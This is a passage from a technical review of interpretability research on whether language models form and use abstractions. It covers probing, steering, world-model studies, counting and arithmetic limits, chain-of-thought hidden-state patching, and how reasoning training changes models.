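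Even a real improvement for Qwen3-14B wouldn't prove that the steering separated the concepts. The added vector was the same for every argument, and this model's errors were mostly in one direction. It rejected 39% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions but accepted only 9% of invalid arguments with plausible ones. A general push towards "valid" might therefore have corrected many errors. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that steering can appear to repair reasoning when it only changes how often a model gives each label.

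The bias towards plausible conclusions may also be less of a problem in newer reasoning models. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that when formal validity conflicted with an everyday reading of an argument, models trained to reason in writing leaned towards formal validity, while models without that training leaned towards the everyday reading.

Reasoning models can still mistake a right answer for sound reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a probe that learned to detect faulty reasoning from solutions that the models had judged correctly. Its accuracy fell below 50% on solutions that the models had misjudged and that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A probe that was also trained on those misjudged solutions still struggled, so changing the probe's threshold would probably not help. In these cases, the right answer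 seems to have distorted the model's representation of the reasoning.

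## When is the abstraction itself missing?

Many of the models in the last section encoded the right answer but didn't give it. Other errors may occur simply because training never produced the abstraction the question needs. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and narrow tricks can predict a lot of text well. A model with only such tricks would do well on familiar questions and fail on unfamiliar ones, and no prompt or patch could bring out a general rule. One well-supported case is the small two-hop models that had never practised using a fact as the second step.

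It is harder to show that a pretrained model lacks an abstraction. A probe may succeed because it computed the answer itself, or fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or assumed the wrong form of representation. A probe's failure is stronger evidence that the abstraction is missing if the same method succeeds on a comparable abstraction or a comparable model. If the abstraction is missing, the model's answers should also get worse when the wording or symbols change but the rule doesn't, and the model should keep failing when the prompt gives it a hint or states the rule.

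### A map that seemed to be missing

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". Their most accurate model, trained on random walks, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets. To rule out occasional errors as the cause, they added errors to true routes at the same rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map".

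In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a nearly complete map inside the same model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could decode the taxi's position from the hidden states with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses this information, they placed the taxi one move from its destination and changed its encoded position to another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. The model chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

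Most of the illegal moves happened because the model lost track of where the taxi was. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its hidden states, so the representations overlap. Late in a long ride, when the taxi is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and interference from other intersections can lead the model to choose a move that is legal at one of them instead. Random errors in true routes don't reproduce this pattern, which may be why the check used by Vafa and colleagues led to the wrong conclusion.

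When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of its correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On rides with forced detours, the share that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. So the model had learned the map but didn't always form a clear representation of where it was. More than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed, so this unclear representation may not be the only problem.

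### A map that probably is missing

Beckmann and colleagues also tested models trained on more direct routes. The table compares the random-walk model with one of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths, which are nearly direct routes.

| Measure | Random walks | Noisy shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections decodable with at least 90% accuracy | 99.6% | 17.1% |
| Moves for which a probe finds the next intersection | 89.2% | 12.2% |
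| Intersections where editing the position usually redirects the taxi | 94.0% | 16.9% |
| Typical error when researchers steer the taxi in a chosen direction | 18.1° | 23.2° |
| Destinations reached despite forced detours | 63.1% | 0.2% |

This is much better evidence that the abstraction is missing. The same methods find a map in one model and little of one in the other, and the second model almost never recovers from a detour. The methods do work on the second model in one respect, since they find a sense of direction nearly as good as the first model's. The second model saw only direct routes in training, and a model can do well on those by heading towards the destination, so learning the streets was less necessary.

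The first three measures are not fully independent, though. Decoding also fails if a model has learned an intersection but doesn't reliably activate its representation. The position edits use averages of the model's own hidden states, so unreliable activation would affect them too.

In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues found that sequence models tend to group situations that allow the same next moves. This looked like a shortcut the models used instead of learning how a domain works. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk model, but that model also had an accurate map. The grouping even helps, because confusing two intersections with the same legal moves doesn't lead to an illegal move.

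### "Next" and "previous"

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for missing abstractions in two ordinary language models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They required an abstraction to stay the same when the presentation changes:

f(t(x)) = f(x)

Here x is a prompt that expresses a concept, t is a change that preserves the concept (such as translation), and f is the model's internal representation.

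The tests covered three verbal concepts (antonym, category and translation), using open questions in different languages and multiple-choice questions. They also covered "next" and "previous" in three formats. One used familiar lists, where the correct "next" answer for "Monday" is "Tuesday". In the other two, the task was to find the nearest letter or word before or after an asterisk in a jumbled row.

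For each attention head, researchers measured how similar its outputs were on every pair of prompts, then correlated this similarity with whether the two prompts shared a concept. The best head had a correlation of 0.75 for the verbal concepts, but no head exceeded 0.16 for "next" and "previous".

They then summed the outputs of the three best heads to make a vector for each concept. Adding the antonym vector to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations made the model more likely to answer with an antonym. A vector from French prompts worked about as well as one from English prompts, but one from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, so even this abstraction transferred only partly. The vectors sometimes represented the right concept when the model's answer was wrong, which would mean that the model had learned the concept but failed to use it.

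Without a shared vector for "next", the 70B model still scored 98% on familiar lists and 62% on the asterisk tasks. It did much worse on letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" The prompt included the alphabet and one worked example. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with a lightly shuffled one and 0% with the two most heavily shuffled.

This appears to meet all three standards. The same method found the verbal concepts, performance fell when the alphabet changed, and showing the model the new alphabet didn't restore it. But the puzzle result comes from 20 prompts per alphabet, so the fall from 35% to 10% is a difference of five answers, from seven correct to two. The model was also poor at the puzzles before the alphabet was shuffled.

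Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their methods detect only linear representations and could miss a nonlinear one. Their score is also high only if the concept dominates a head's output. A head that mostly encoded the format and used a small part of its output for "next" or "previous" would score low, though a linear probe might still separate the two. Recalling the day after Monday is also quite a different operation from searching a row for an asterisk, even if people use the word "next" for both. The results are good evidence that these two models lack one dominant vector for "next", but weaker evidence that they have no general concept of it.

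A missing or weak concept of "next" could help explain why models struggled to apply rules to the grids that Lepori and colleagues gave them.

### Counting up to a limit

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave models strings such as "a, a, a" and asked how many items there were. All 126 model variants lost count at some length. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items. A linear readout of the count worked up to that point and then failed, and moving the hidden state back to where it should have been according to the readout didn't reliably correct the answers. Dai and Fan concluded that models count by running through a limited stock of internal states, much like a person counting on fingers, rather than by applying a general rule.

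A later version of the study, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan), revised this account after extending the test to 205 models. The typical model lost count at 50 items and the best at 627. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion weights, the readout in an early layer still rose with the true count beyond the model's limit, although less steeply, while the readout in the last layer fell. No readout was exact beyond the limit. The early layers therefore contain rough information about the quantity that doesn't reach the answer. This is partly a failure of use, but the exact count seems to be lost.

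Another experiment suggests that models have learned something like "add one". Dai and Fan replaced the hidden states of the last few items with those from a string of a different length, then let the model read more items. In gpt-oss-20b, the answer continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases. This happened less often in Gemma 4 26B (9 of 20) and gpt-oss-120b (7 of 18). A model that only matched whole strings to memorised totals should not be able to continue from a transplanted count.

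Some errors beyond the limit are partly correct counts rather than guesses. Of 47 wrong answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 were exactly 100 too low, so the model had counted the rest correctly.

Changing the symbols in a string can greatly affect how high a model can count. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs did. Still, across 16 models and 11 kinds of string, 77% of the variation in this limit (on a logarithmic scale) came from differences between models and only 6% from the symbols. Among the six open models, whose limits were closer together, 39% came from the model and 30% from the symbols. Counting in these models is partly abstract, since it works on different kinds of string but its limit depends on the symbols. The models seem to lack a counter that works at any length.

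### Adding by a rule or by other means

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models solve maths "with a bag of heuristics". If so, a model could get many sums right without having learned a general procedure for addition.

Right answers can't rule this out. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, use an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quus":

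x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Someone who has only summed numbers below 57 could have been using addition or a different rule that gives the same answers in that range. A limited set of wrong answers is also inconclusive, because a model that has learned addition could still make occasional mistakes.

Barman and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt, giving models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asking them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. As with the Tower of Hanoi, small slips could account for most of this decline. If each digit is one step and all steps are equally reliable, 90% accuracy on five digits implies about 97.9% per step, which predicts about 48% on 35 digits. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to zero, while the same calculation predicts 25%,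 so slips explain less of its decline.

However, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. The model must have reached the other 66 at least partly by some other method. It could have been a set of heuristics or a different general method, and the written steps don't show which.

In another test, models had to turn a word problem into a formula, such as (a − b − c)d, and then apply it to a new problem. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the numbers covered a more extreme range. In these failures, the model had stated the general relationship correctly, so the problem lay in the calculation.

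### Labelling errors as failures to abstract

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, argue that abstraction is usually what fails in today's models. They gave 14 models 1,054 puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples of a transformation and applying it to a new input. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 40.9%. They then used GPT-5 mini to classify each model's errors from its written reasoning. They report that the most common type of error in every model was failure to infer the rule.

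Their own figures contradict this for at least two models. The rate of "collapse", a category for broken reasoning or formatting, was 84.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 100% for Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3 Pro may be a third. Its collapse rate was 39.7%, and if that is a share of all puzzles, its right answers and collapses leave only 19.4% for all other errors.

The labels are fairly consistent. A computer science undergraduate independently labelled 90 errors and agreed with GPT-5 mini on 75 of them. But consistent labels don't show why a model made an error. When a model states the wrong rule for a puzzle, any of the three failures could be the reason.

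The examples may also fit more than one rule. Ma and colleagues checked that each transformation had an inverse, so that a program could recover the input from the output. This ensures that the intended rule gives a definite answer, but not that a few examples are enough to identify that rule. A model that infers another rule consistent with the examples would still count as wrong.

People's scores are a further reason for caution about inferring a missing abstraction from a low score. On a subset of 108 puzzles, five computer science PhD participants averaged 68.5%, which Ma and colleagues use as the human score. Five undergraduates from other subjects averaged 25.2%, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 39.8%, though they probably understand the concepts of rotating a grid and reversing a list.

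Changing the symbols is more informative than the labels. When Ma and colleagues replaced the puzzles' symbols but kept the rules, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's barely changed (34.2% to 32.5%). Many of GPT-5's extra errors must involve rules it could infer with the original symbols, so "not formed" describes those cases better than "not learned".

The amount of reasoning also seems to matter. On the same 108 puzzles, GPT-5 scored 38.0% using an average of 3,175 tokens, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 23.2% using 989. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.4 had learned fewer of the relevant abstractions.

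### Reusable parts in programming

Some recent models do have the kind of portable abstraction that Opiełka and colleagues couldn't find for "next". *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent what a program computes separately from the language it is written in. For example, a model might use the same representation of "add up the digits" for Java and Haskell.

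Researchers gave 26 models prompts that each described a program and ended with the same standard text. After a model had read the prompt, they blocked its attention to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the standard text. The models that were best at coding could often still write correct code.

They then edited the stored state. To change a Java program from adding digits to multiplying them, they calculated:

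edit = average over the other languages of [Z(multiply, language) − Z(add, language)]

Z is the stored state at the end of the prompt. Subtracting within each language removes most of what is specific to that language. Java is left out of the average to test whether the edit transfers to it. An edit succeeded only if the resulting program passed six output tests.

Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B passed the tests, as did RWKV-7 13B, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. In these models, edits from other languages generally worked nearly as well as edits from the same language. Separate edits could also supply both the function and the language when the prompt specified neither. Adding a third edit, for whether the program should use a loop or call itself, was much less reliable. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, failed the tests.

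In a related test, Gemma-4-31B was shown an example program, and the resulting state was transferred to a prompt without the example. The model wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 cases and never reproduced the example exactly, so the stored state isn't just a copy of a program. But the parts are not completely separate. An edit from Haskell could make a model write valid Java in a style closer to Haskell.

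The main editing tests covered only four programming tasks, all of which the models could already do with the description hidden. The prompts used identical wording for each function, which Christensen and colleagues say probably helped. The models that passed are also much newer than Llama 3.1, so the contrast with "next" and "previous" may reflect progress in models as well as a difference between concepts. Running the test for "next" on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 would help distinguish these explanations.

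Pythia may store these abstractions somewhere else, so its failure doesn't prove that it lacks them. Christensen and colleagues showed this problem with two tiny transformers that were trained on an artificial version of the task and predicted the data almost equally well. Combined edits of function and language worked 99% of the time in the model that could attend only to the last eight tokens, but only 9% of the time in the model that could attend to the whole text. The second model could always look back at the earlier text, so it didn't need to store the information where the researchers made their edits.

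## What do written reasoning and reasoning training change?

Writing out its reasoning let GPT-4o correctly answer most of the filtered two-hop questions that it got wrong when it answered directly. Gains like this have at least three possible explanations, which imply different things about what the model lacked before it started writing.

### Three accounts of why writing helps

The simplest explanation for why written reasoning helps is that writing down an intermediate result, such as "John Lennon", returns it to the first layer in a form the model can use. This fits the two-hop studies, in which models often identified the bridge entity too late or in a form that the next step couldn't use.

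Writing also gives a model more computation. A 200-token solution involves about 200 more passes than an immediate answer, whatever the tokens are.

Finally, writing out its reasoning may give a model a representation it didn't have when it finished reading the question. For example, the model might come to represent an ordinary word with a new meaning as it works through a puzzle with unfamiliar rules.

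If written reasoning helps because it gives the model extra computation, a row of dots as long as the solution should help about as much as the solution itself. If it helps because the model can read back its intermediate results, the benefit should depend on what the text contains, and another model's solution should work too. If writing builds new representations, the hidden states for the same word should change as the solution gets longer, and inserting the later states early on should improve the answer. More than one account can be true, because the model may build new representations from the written results.

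### Dots, repeated questions and borrowed solutions

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of computation by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a problem followed by various texts and using probes to decode the correct answer from the model's last hidden state. Some of the texts were solutions written by the model itself, by its base model (the version before any further training) or by a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The controls were a row of dots, a solution to an unrelated problem, and repeated copies of the question.

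None of the controls made the answer easier to decode. With real solutions, the result depended mostly on which model had written them. When Qwen read another model's solution, the probe's accuracy was closer to the accuracy on that model than to the accuracy on Qwen reading its own solution. DeepSeek-R1's solutions also made the answer easier to decode from the base model.

This is good evidence that extra computation isn't the main benefit for a model of this size, although filler did raise Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop scores. It is weaker evidence about new representations, because a solution usually ends up stating the answer, and the probe may have decoded an answer already in the text.

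### Copying one state from a written solution

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested whether the hidden states from a written solution are useful without its text. The model first wrote solutions to 1,319 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and the researchers saved its hidden states. They then asked each question again with an instruction to give only the number. In this second run, they replaced the prompt's last hidden state at one layer with a saved state from the same layer, and let the model continue for up to 400 tokens.

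| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | At least one patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks because each question had roughly 2,700 chances to succeed: LLaMA's solutions averaged about 170 tokens, and the researchers tried each token at 16 layers. Even so, about a quarter of LLaMA's patches worked, which is about three times its accuracy when it answered directly.

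As a control, the researchers took patches that had worked and replaced the saved states with random vectors of the same length. The model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time. The content of the state therefore matters. But with so many attempts per question, the model might also have solved many questions at least once using random vectors. The researchers don't report how many.

Many patches seem to have worked by overriding the instruction not to show any steps. After a patch, LLaMA was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer, which is hardly better than without a patch.

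The most useful states also came from the first quarter of the solution, before most of the arithmetic. Given enough room to write, the model solved up to 80% of the questions using the state from the best single position and layer in that quarter, close to the 84.6% it solved with ordinary written reasoning. A state that early is unlikely to contain the final answer, and the model still had to write the steps afterwards. This fits the account in which the model relies mostly on the results it writes down.

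Patches also produced correct answers to all but six of the 211 questions that LLaMA's written solutions got wrong. One question asks how to set an oven for a recipe that calls for 520 degrees, when the oven reaches 468 at a setting of 450. The original solution raised 520 by 4% and answered 541. After a patch, the model correctly wrote "520 / 1.04 = 500". Mehrafarin and colleagues take such cases as evidence that failed solutions still contain the information needed to solve the problem. But each patch gives the model another attempt, and a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. Comparing the patches with an equal number of fresh solutions would show how much the saved states add.

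### A direction for each question

In a follow-up in November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the saved states that had produced the right answer (c⁺) and those that had not (c⁻), then combined the averages:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to point along d, without changing its length. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

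| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation towards the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Rotation towards one direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

When given a separate direction for each question, the model was more accurate than with written reasoning and wrote only 19 tokens on average, about a tenth as many. The researchers conclude that written reasoning isn't the shortest way to reach this accuracy.

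However, they needed the correct answer to build each direction, because it determined which states counted as successes. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chose from a few options. If the right answer is "True", the successful states may just be those that push the model towards "True", and their average would also push it that way. On Boolean expressions, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 58% to almost 100% with only 3 tokens per question, as we would expect if the direction contained the answer.

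The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way because there are no options to choose from. On GSM8K, LLaMA improved from 9% to 86% and wrote an average of 39 tokens of brief working, such as "$21 + $50 = $71". A single direction for the whole task also raised accuracy, to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multi-step arithmetic. So part of the effect is probably a general push to write out the calculation. For these problems, the model seems to need the written steps but not most of the prose around them.

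Nobody has yet found a way to get the full benefit without the correct answer. When the researchers trained a program to predict the direction from the question alone, accuracy stayed the same as with direct answers.

### What changes when a model trains to reason

Developers train models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning or through distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions by a stronger one.

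Zhang, Li and colleagues compared seven related Qwen models at different stages of training. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, training raised the accuracy of written answers by up to 30 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of probes applied before the model started writing by only 2 points. On competition maths, written accuracy rose by 49 points and probe accuracy by 11. So training mostly improved what the model worked out while writing, rather than what it had worked out by the end of the question.

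The absolute probe scores are uncertain because the researchers also adjusted some of the model's input embeddings while training the probes. With this method, a network with random weights scored 57% on one task, where guessing would score 25%. But this doesn't easily explain why training the model improved the scores so little.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the effect of training from parts of the base model. They studied nine pairs, each with a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it. The method has three steps:

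- They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's hidden states, averaged over each sentence, to sort its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
- For each category, they trained a steering direction in the base model. Adding it should make the base model choose the thinking model's next token at points where the two models disagree.
- They then had the base model write a solution while the thinking model read along. Where the models disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's hidden state determined the category, and the researchers added the matching direction to the base model.

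They measured how much of the improvement from training this hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking model − base)

Average recovery was about 76% for the four models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for the four trained by distillation. The table compares the GSM8K accuracy of three thinking models that started from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Recovery |
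|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Venhoff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, because this training rewards the model's own solutions. A distilled model has to imitate a teacher that may reason in ways the base model can't, so directions in the base model recover less of the improvement from distillation than from reinforcement learning.

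Their controls support the idea that the directions matter. In the two reinforcement-trained pairs they tested, choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. But the thinking model decided when to intervene and which category to use, and those decisions may be most of the difficulty. The researchers also acknowledge that the figure for distillation may be low because their method failed to find directions that do exist.

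### New meanings for old words

The strongest evidence that writing can build an abstraction comes from a planning puzzle whose actions have misleading names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues tested QwQ-32B on Blocksworld, in which a player rearranges stacked blocks, and on a version that replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words. "Pick up" might become "attack", though the prompt still gives the rules. QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% in one renamed version, where it wrote about 16,000 tokens on average. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score fell from 38% to zero.

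The researchers created 15 sets of names for the actions in Blocksworld and tracked QwQ's hidden states for each action while it reasoned. At first, the states for the same action under different names had little in common. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, they became more like each other and more like the states for that action in ordinary Blocksworld. The model's representation of a name such as "attack" had come to depend on the action's role in the puzzle, as an abstraction requires.

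Researchers tested whether QwQ uses these representations by averaging them from later in successful solutions and inserting the averages into its early reasoning on other puzzles. From about the middle layers onwards, averages across all sets of names helped most, followed by averages from the puzzle's own set, then random vectors. The gains were small on average but reached about 10 percentage points for some sets. In early layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they disrupted the words' usual meanings. Subtracting the new representations reduced accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting mismatched ones. QwQ therefore seems to use these abstractions, but they explain only part of its success.

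QwQ's base model formed similar representations when it read QwQ's solutions, though slightly more slowly. The model could therefore give a word a new meaning before reasoning training, which taught it to write the long text that elicits this ability. On the renamed puzzles, a model that answers immediately may never form the abstraction it needs, even though it has learned how to form one.

This result also makes it less clear that distillation teaches entirely new ways of reasoning. QwQ's training included distillation, yet its base model could follow QwQ's reasoning well enough to form the same abstractions. Base models also benefited from reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they may be able to follow kinds of reasoning that they rarely produce.

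### Does reinforcement learning create skills?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or draws out existing ones. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that research from 2025 found that base models overtake their trained versions when each gets hundreds of attempts per problem, and that the trained models solve almost no problems that their base models can't.

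*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Longer training did add a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's word choices. They used 120 problems from the AIME, a school maths competition, which Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of the time before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. They let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing these tokens, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.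 Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

The base model can evidently carry out most of the solution once something else makes the key choices. Still, 4% of a typical solution is about 250 tokens, enough to give a lot of guidance. Using the base model's own top choices at the same points worked much less well than using the trained model's, so training had improved those choices.

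There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can do more. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two papers from 2025. According to one paper's title, models learn new skills by composing old ones, and according to the other's, prolonged training expands the limits of their reasoning. Composition would be an important exception because a model can know both facts in a two-hop question and still lack the operation that combines them.

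*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning may not extend a model's abilities. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same reward, so the model can't learn which attempt was better. The researchers gave models a teacher's help on a few problems near the limit of the models' ability, so that some attempts succeeded and training could reinforce them. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the teacher supplied part of the new reasoning, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone can create it.

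The two sides partly disagree about what counts as having a skill. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%, the model could already produce the solution, and training made it far more reliable. A problem that the base model never solves in hundreds of attempts is more likely to require something it hasn't learned. Most of the evidence here suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning improves reliability more than it teaches new skills, but that evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights.

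### Finding the step where a solution fails

Repeated attempts can also help diagnose a single failed solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected failed solutions to hard maths problems from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. They cut each solution at various steps and had the model continue from there, usually 8 times and sometimes 16. The share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reach the right answer estimates V, the chance of success from that step.

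A solution can recover after a bad patch, so they also calculated the best chance at that step or any later one:

V*ₜ = the highest value of V from step t onwards

They treated a solution as unrecoverable once V* was 10% or less, which gives three types of failure:

- In a capability gap, the solution is unrecoverable from the start.
- In a wrong turn, which the paper calls a PIT, the solution is recoverable at first but becomes unrecoverable at a particular step.
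- In a near miss, the solution is still recoverable at the last step they checked, but the original attempt ends with a wrong answer.

Suppose 5 of 8 continuations succeed from the start of a solution, 4 of 8 succeed after step 4, and none succeed after step 6 or any later step. This solution has a wrong turn at step 6. If 3 of 8 still succeeded at the last step, the solution would be a near miss.

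Capability gaps made up more than half of the failures at both sizes. Wrong turns were the next most common and typically came 70% to 75% of the way through a solution.

A capability gap doesn't prove that the model lacks an abstraction. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would get at least one of 8 continuations right only about 8% of the time, although it would probably succeed within 256 attempts. The continuations were also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original solutions could use about 16,000, so some may have run out of space. A near miss or a wrong turn is more informative, because the model reached the right answer from at least one point in the same solution.

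Subhnil and colleagues then tested whether probes could make the same diagnosis without the rollouts. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUC of 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text. But the probe often rated wrong solutions as probably right, including 81% of wrong turns, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses for the larger model.

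These differences depended on how the researchers trained the probe. The first probe usually gave wrong turns higher scores than near misses, while another, trained partly on the rollout results, did the opposite with the same hidden states. A separate classifier distinguished capability gaps from wrong turns somewhat better than methods that didn't use the model's internal activity, but only after the model had finished its solution.

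Finding the step where a solution goes wrong was harder still. A simple rule that guessed the step from the solution's length came within two steps 46.9% of the time for the smaller model. Probes trained for this task averaged 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of 10 runs, although averaging several probes gave a small improvement in one set-up. The hidden states may still contain the information, since the researchers labelled each step using only a few rollouts, and in about half of the solutions the state they used for the final step came from an earlier one.

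## Does a model possess an abstraction that it cannot use?

Probes sometimes find a property in a model's hidden states that seems to have no effect on its answers. On causal questions, for example, probes seemed to detect the right answer in the hidden states while the models did no better than guessing. Whether such a model has an abstraction it can't use depends on why attempts to make the signal useful have failed, and on what counts as having an abstraction.

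### Readable early, but without a detectable effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked a signal through the training of Pythia, a family of open models released with saved copies from many stages of training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight stages from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The models were tested on four kinds of task, including one that added distracting cues and one that set the right answer against an answer the model already favoured.

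From step 1,000 onwards, a linear probe could read the target property almost perfectly at every model size (AUC of at least 0.99). The largest model's own answer scores started close to chance (0.524) and reached 0.909 only at the last stage.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured how far this moved the correct answer's score relative to that of the strongest competing answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, the effect was no different from that of random directions. Steering towards the right answer made it less likely in four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, and more likely in one. Chance alone would produce about two results this extreme among 48.

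The test was weak for the larger models. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016, while a random push typically moved the score by 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion weights and by 0.033 in the one with 12 billion. An effect as large as any in the smaller models could therefore have gone unnoticed. The push was also modest, since Xun added 1 along the probe's direction, and the largest model's hidden state typically had a component of 2.16 in that direction by the end of training. Xun also tried other strengths, and the response stayed flat.

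Even a firm null result here wouldn't show that the model fails to use what it has learned. By the end of training, the largest model's answers reflected the property quite well, so it must have been using some representation of it. The experiment shows only that adding this direction at this layer was a poor way to change the answer. The probe could read the property after less than 1% of training, so it may have relied on something simple in the prompt.

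### Two attempts to release a signal

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studied a clearer failure in a transformer with only 25.7 million weights. The model read observations from an invented world and predicted what would happen if someone changed one variable. In some worlds, two variables rose together even though raising one would lower the other. The model tended to follow the misleading correlation, although earlier work had decoded the causal structure from its hidden states.

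In 48 suitable worlds out of 608, copying whole hidden states at the evidence tokens from a matching run without the suppression reproduced on average 89% of the change in behaviour that came from blanking out the evidence. Xun takes this as proof that the causal structure is present in the model and can be released. But a patch could score well on this measure by removing the misleading evidence, without supplying any information about causes.

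Xun then tried to get the same benefit by adding a single direction, calculated separately for each prompt. The test fitted a line to the model's predictions in 50 misleading worlds:

predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0. The edit made the model less biased, reducing b from 0.38 to 0.26, though this was still far above the target of 0.08. It also made the model less responsive to the true effect, reducing a from 0.82 to 0.57. After the edit, the model got the sign wrong in 21 of the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, compared with 25 before.

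The direction was an average over all the evidence tokens, so it lost any differences between them. The copied states preserved those differences, which could explain much of the gap between the two methods. Xun also scored the two methods on different worlds and with different measures.

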